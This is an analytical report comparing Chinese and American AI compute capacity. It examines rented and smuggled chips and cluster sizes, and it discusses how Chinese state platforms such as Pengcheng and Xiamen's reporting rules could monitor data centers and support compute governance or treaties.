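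Rented compute is the least certain part of the total. Zakaria estimates it at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, with the largest projects in Southeast Asia, including a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million, a wide range that mainly reflects how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. American and Chinese policies both encourage renting abroad. American rules generally allow Chinese firms to rent chips abroad that they could not import, and Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware, has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

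### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese officials rank China second in the world in intelligent computing capacity and do not claim to have caught up with the United States. The head of the National Data Administration gave that ranking in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), and his agency repeated it in June 2026. The best-known claim of near parity comes from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was lobbying for permission to sell chips in China. Blablová and Rahman report that he said China was "right behind us".

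Estimates based on chips show a large American lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares total capacity, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns the chips. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to find where the chips went.

| Estimate | US share of world total | China's share | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
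| RAND, total capacity, May 2025 | 77% | 12% | About 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, location of chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |

The ownership estimate exaggerates the American lead because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these make up about 3% of the world total, and adding them to China's share reduces the ratio to roughly 9 to 1. The customs-based estimate is the newest and the best guide to what is physically in each country. If rented chips are included, China has access to 14% of the world total (Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e out of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts), and the American lead falls to about 5 to 1. The figure of "roughly 10 times" in RAND's text doesn't match the percentages in its own chart.

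The gap in new supply is even wider. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) projects that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is nearly as much as China's entire official capacity in June.

China's 2030 target for AI computing power would not close the gap with the United States. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts the target at 9,800 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 9.9 million Nvidia H100 chips if officials keep counting at 16-bit precision (FP16). Nvidia should ship more than twice that much computing power in 2026. The target requires growth of about 40% a year, well below the 177% growth in the year to June 2026, so Chinese planners may have chosen a number they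 were sure to beat.

### What the totals mean for training the best models

A country with less total compute can still train an excellent model. RAND compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still build one flagship product. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of V3, the model underlying R1. Corvino's estimated training pool of 128,000 H100e could do that work in less than a day if all of it ran together. RAND expects the shortage to limit how many models China can train at once, how many experiments its developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* likewise finds that compute shortages are holding back Chinese labs, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

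Training the most capable models also depends on what kind of chips a country has. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries, each with computing power equal to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, concentrated at a few sites. The other has 7 million mostly weak chips, and its 50,000 best ones are scattered. The second country's chips sit idle longer while data arrives from memory and from other chips, so ChinaTalk concludes that it could not train the next generation of models. China is better placed than this imaginary country because about a quarter of the compute inside its borders is smuggled Nvidia chips, many of them advanced. But those chips are useful for a very large training run only if one developer can gather enough of them.

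Chinese chips are improving but are still far behind American ones. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman found that Western hardware had trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, and that many Chinese teams kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. But Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

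Memory limits how many good AI chips Huawei can make. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. Chinese firms have only begun to produce this memory in quantity, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign-made memory in 2026. Half of Huawei's output that year will be a version with slower memory, which suits the first stage of inference better than training. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the 950DT, which has faster memory.

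DeepSeek wants half that number for one site. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, or about 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and does not currently plan to train models on them.

### Cluster size, and whether distant sites can work as one

CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that training large models from scratch takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips, while smaller centers can handle inference and adjustments to finished models. China had 52 facilities above that size by mid-2026, according to the Digital China Summit (2026) website. But 10,000 Ascend 910Cs equal only about 7,600 H100s, and American sites are now far larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies partly on satellite images, puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in the program's Inner Mongolia hub, at the equivalent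 of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, more than half of China's official total. China may have bigger sites that outsiders have missed, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

If China could combine its data centers into one computer, the size of each site would matter much less. The obstacle is the amount of data they would have to exchange. In ordinary large-scale training, each chip calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and all the chips then combine their corrections before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits is 2 terabytes. Sending it takes more than four hours at one gigabit per second and 40 seconds at 400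 gigabits per second, and training takes many thousands of such steps. Distance adds far less delay, only 10 milliseconds on a 2,000-kilometer cable.

Developers can reduce the traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for longer before merging the results, though this can make the training less effective. Mixed hardware also slows training, because fast chips have to wait for slow ones at every exchange. The Chinese government treats much of this as unfinished research. The task list for MIIT's 2025 challenge campaign, which the Shantou government posted, includes developing software that can manage different kinds of chips across regions. It also includes a 2026 goal of keeping a training run stable for 30 days on 10,000 chips, at a time when the largest American sites had far more. For now, the national computing network is much better suited to sending a whole job to one site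 with free capacity than to splitting a frontier training run among several.

Renting a large site abroad avoids the problem. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of latency. A reader objected that the distance to an overseas data center doesn't prevent training, which is correct because only the chips within a training run need to be close together. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The rented sites have some of the most advanced chips available to Chinese developers, so the next frontier model from a company like ByteDance could be trained in Johor instead of Inner Mongolia. Washington could cut off access to those chips by changing its rules on cloud services.

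## What the Chinese state can see and direct

Cutting off access to rented chips would be a form of compute governance, which means using knowledge and control of chips and data centers to regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for it. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, but chips are physical objects, and a large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power. Sellers and landlords can refuse to supply chips, anyone can calculate how much computing power a given number of them provides, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government that tracks chips can therefore find out who can build powerful AI, direct capacity to the projects it prefers, and enforce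 its rules on everyone else.

Sastry and colleagues want regulators to pay attention during training because a finished model is much harder to control. A copy can run on relatively few chips, and thieves can steal it. But they warn that regulators can learn only so much about how chips are used from a list of chips and their owners, since most AI developers rent their computing power. To regulate AI through computing power, a government would need to know where that power is, how busy it is, and who is using it for what. It would also need to be able to refuse or stop a use.

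China's national systems show officials where most of the country's AI capacity is and how busy it is. There is little evidence that these systems identify training runs, and the state's power to stop a run comes mainly from sources other than these systems.

### Where the capacity is and how busy it is

The state's main tool for monitoring and scheduling computing resources is a platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by the end of March 2026, about 72% of the national total. Wang and Wu report that it covers all ten hub clusters and some capacity elsewhere, and that it shows the distribution, workload and utilization of computing resources in real time.

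The 28% of China's intelligent computing that was off the platform in March is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or six of Huawei's data centers at Horinger. The hubs have more than 80% of the country's intelligent computing, so at least 130 EFLOPS of the unconnected capacity must have been inside the hub regions, presumably outside the designated clusters. That much computing is enough for a very large training run if the chips are good and close together.

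The platform can direct much less computing power than it monitors. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article on the website of a state trade promotion body, reports 1,129 monitored facilities but only 110,000 PFLOPS (110 EFLOPS) that the platform can schedule. These figures come from the National Data Administration's annual report, which, according to Gao, was published on June 8, 2026 and covers 2025. The article doesn't date the figures exactly, but they probably describe the end of 2025, three months before the 1,370 EFLOPS figure.

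On that assumption, the platform could schedule the equivalent of 7% of China's intelligent computing at the time. The share is still only 8% of the capacity the platform monitored in March. Both percentages are rough, because the article doesn't give the precision of the 110 EFLOPS or specify whether it includes ordinary servers. The capacity it can schedule is still much larger than in 2023, when an earlier state network, China Computing Net, pooled just over 3 EFLOPS, according to Feng in *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces*.

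Some large AI sites have joined the scheduling system. In July 2026, a Guiyang newspaper reported on one such center, in Zhengzhou, with tens of thousands of Chinese AI chips. An executive at Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, told the paper that moving work between centers and into quiet hours had raised the network's utilization from under 50% to full capacity. Sugon has an interest in the system's success, and few computing networks stay completely full for long.

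### The industry ministry's parallel system

MIIT has a separate "interconnection" system, which works more like a marketplace. CAICT, the ministry's think tank, launched the system's national platform in July 2024. According to a note on the launch, customers could search for providers and see how much of their capacity was in use at that moment, along with the number and performance of their AI chips.

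The ministry's interconnection plan gives every pool of computing power an identification code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. The ministry aimed to link the "public" computing resources of China's leading providers by 2026 and nearly all such resources by 2028. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* compares the intended result to plugging into an electrical grid.

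The ministry designed the system partly for supervision. Under a construction plan posted by the Shanghai government, a provider registers, gets a code and files it with the national platform. Regional platforms then collect live business information from data centers, trading platforms, dispatchers and applications, and pass it to the national platform. Companies build the market functions, while the local branches of the communications regulator build the identification and monitoring systems.

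In September 2026 the ministry announced that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", China Daily reported. "Nationwide" probably means that some data arrives from every region, not that officials can see every data center. Officials had approved 17 regional nodes, and two weeks after the announcement the national platform was still connecting the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The national platform had just over 200 service providers and more than 10,000 business users, up from the 100 providers and 1,000 users that Zhu (2025) reported for July 2025 in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*.

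The word "public" may leave a bigger gap. The plan doesn't define it, but it most likely refers to capacity that providers offer to outside customers. If so, a company that trains models on its own chips might never have to register that capacity. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia could fall outside the system for this reason.

### Who is using it, and for what

Official accounts of the Pengcheng platform do not mention customers or training runs. The ministry's system probably holds more information about customers, because they register and order through it, and it also collects information about applications. But the construction plan doesn't list the exact data, so it is unclear whether officials in Beijing could tell a chatbot from a training run.

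The best evidence of what a Chinese platform can record comes from Xiamen, a coastal city outside the eight hubs. A technical specification for the city's computing platform, dated November 2025, requires data centers to list each AI chip by brand and model, and each customer by name, registration number and industry. Every day, they must report how much computing power each customer used, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips, along with hourly readings of the customer's processor, memory and network use. They must also upload the contracts, including the dates, price and intended use.

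The list of intended uses has 13 codes, including transport, medicine, finance and agriculture. None is for model training, although centers can add a description. Officials could still learn a lot from the other records. Sastry and colleagues point out that data center operators already know how much computing each customer buys, which can rule out the development of some models. Suppose a Xiamen customer rents 100 PFLOPS for 30 days, or about 73,000 H100-hours. That is less than 3% of what DeepSeek reported using for the main training of V3. The customer can't have trained a comparable model in that time on those chips alone, unless its methods were vastly more efficient.

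A customer could evade this check by spreading the work over several cities, but a national database could link the pieces by registration number and add them up. The hourly readings would also help identify training. Sastry and colleagues explain that computers serving a model to customers need constant internet traffic, while those training one usually read data stored on site. If a customer's chips are busy for weeks while its external connection is quiet, the customer is probably training a model. None of this would reveal whether the model was dangerous.

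Xiamen's overall usage rate is the share of capacity that a center has rented out, so a center that has leased half its chips reports 50% even if its tenants leave them idle. Only the hourly readings measure how much the chips are actually used. If the national platform relies on figures like the overall rate, its displays could make half-idle centers look busy.

Xiamen's rules are only weak evidence about the national systems, because they apply to one city and rely on data centers to supply the information themselves. They do show that Chinese officials can use ordinary software to request detailed records about customers, without any special equipment on the chips.

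### Refusing or stopping a use

Officials describe the national network as scheduling customers' jobs on suitable capacity that owners have made available. This is different from approving the jobs, and the published descriptions of the two systems include no procedure for blocking a job because of the model it would produce. The interconnection plan provides for emergency drills, but these are meant to keep services running.

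In a newsletter article, *The Chinese Document That Changes Everything About AI Competition*, Wilcox argues that the state would have far greater powers. He read technical guidelines for the monitoring and scheduling platform and concluded that the state would be able to use every processor in China, including graphics cards in gaming PCs. He also claims that officials would see what people compute, and that processor owners could join the network but never leave it.

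The phrases Wilcox quotes don't establish any of this. "Unified scheduling" is an ordinary description of a system that assigns work to many computers, and "effectiveness evaluation" need not involve inspecting anyone's work. The ministry's separate interconnection plan calls for rules on how providers leave. Wilcox also miscalculates the power of China's gaming PCs. His own assumptions of at least 80 million graphics cards at 10 trillion operations per second each give 800 EFLOPS, a thousand times his figure of 800 PFLOPS. But one passage he cites guarantees minimum computing services during extreme market fluctuations or supply crises, which suggests that planners expect to ration some capacity in an emergency.

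The state has stronger forms of control outside the network, beginning with its power to prevent construction. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarizes a 2025 Reuters report, describes stricter project reviews by the NDRC and a ban on small computing facilities funded by local governments. New projects may need signed purchase contracts and evidence that they will meet a minimum level of use. Companies and local governments scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The NDRC wanted to stop overbuilding, but its reviews could also let it learn early who will use a large data center.

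State telecom companies have built many of the data centers in the hubs. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of China and the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the government can influence such firms as a shareholder as well as a regulator. A state telecom company would find it very hard to refuse an order to disconnect a tenant. Private data center owners would have more room to resist, though probably not much.

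Beijing also influences what hardware developers can train with, through its planned quota for Chinese suppliers and its rule against using Nvidia hardware at home. Xiamen's daily count of Chinese and Nvidia computing would make such rules easier to enforce. But the rules serve industrial policy, and a developer that follows them can train any model its chips can handle.

China also regulates AI services directly. By the end of 2025, developers had completed official filings for 748 generative AI services, according to CCPIT. Computing records would give the state the most additional information before a company files, while it is still training a model or using it only internally.

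### Could the records support safety rules or a treaty?

Beijing could use these powers to enforce safety rules. It could require customers who use more than a certain amount of computing to declare their training runs and test the resulting models, then search records like Xiamen's for anyone who failed to do so. If a company refused, the state could order its data center operator to disconnect it.

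No Western think tank appears to have argued that EDWC could help make AI safer. Wilcox comes closest, but he writes about state control in wartime. The idea is therefore an inference that combines the general theory of Sastry and colleagues with Chinese descriptions of the network.

The officials who run the network have given a different reason for monitoring it. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory told Wang and Wu that the monitoring system "serves as the eyes of the computing power network" and that efficient scheduling depends on it. The interconnection plan likewise aims to make public computing more efficient and improve its services. The plan also calls for officials to treat interconnection as a way to modernize regulation of the information and communications industry, but this could mean better telecom supervision as easily as oversight of AI.

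Officials could also misuse a system that identifies users. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. Xiamen's specification exempts no customers, and one of its sample entries is a school. A safety rule would need data on only the few customers with enough computing to train an advanced model.

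An international agreement would also face a problem of trust. Sastry and colleagues argue that when countries can't see how a rival is using its computing power, suspicion can lead them to invest more. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for a larger American arsenal. The "6,000 times" headline about China's computing power could have a similar effect. Reliable Chinese records would help correct such mistakes, but foreign governments currently have no way to check them.

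Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but most such buildings contain ordinary servers rather than AI chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to verify more without exposing business secrets. Chips could keep secure logs of their work, which developers could show to inspectors, and developers could provide mathematical evidence of how much computing a training run used. These methods need more research before a treaty could depend on them.

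Even honest Chinese records would omit the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But smuggled chips are in China, and a data center that followed rules like Xiamen's would have to list them by model. Beijing may therefore know more about smuggling than Washington does. It would also have a reason to keep the records closed, since American prosecutors could use them as evidence.

### What Washington can see

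The United States has no equivalent of the Pengcheng platform, but for a time it had rules that dealt more directly with training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total power of large computing clusters, notify the government before training the most advanced models, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

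American officials would have fewer companies to question than their Chinese counterparts. Jernite and colleagues put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 84% of the US cloud market in late 2024, whereas China's AI cloud business is spread across more companies. They also find that the US government can pressure leading AI developers through contracts and national-security designations. This gives it considerable power over a few companies, but not a regular record of what they or their customers compute.

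This weakness matters most for chips that Chinese companies rent. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but the rule has not taken effect. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. A training run at ByteDance's Oracle-run cluster in Johor would not appear on Pengcheng's screens. Oracle would probably have the most useful record, so an agreement on Chinese training runs would need data from American companies as well as from Beijing.
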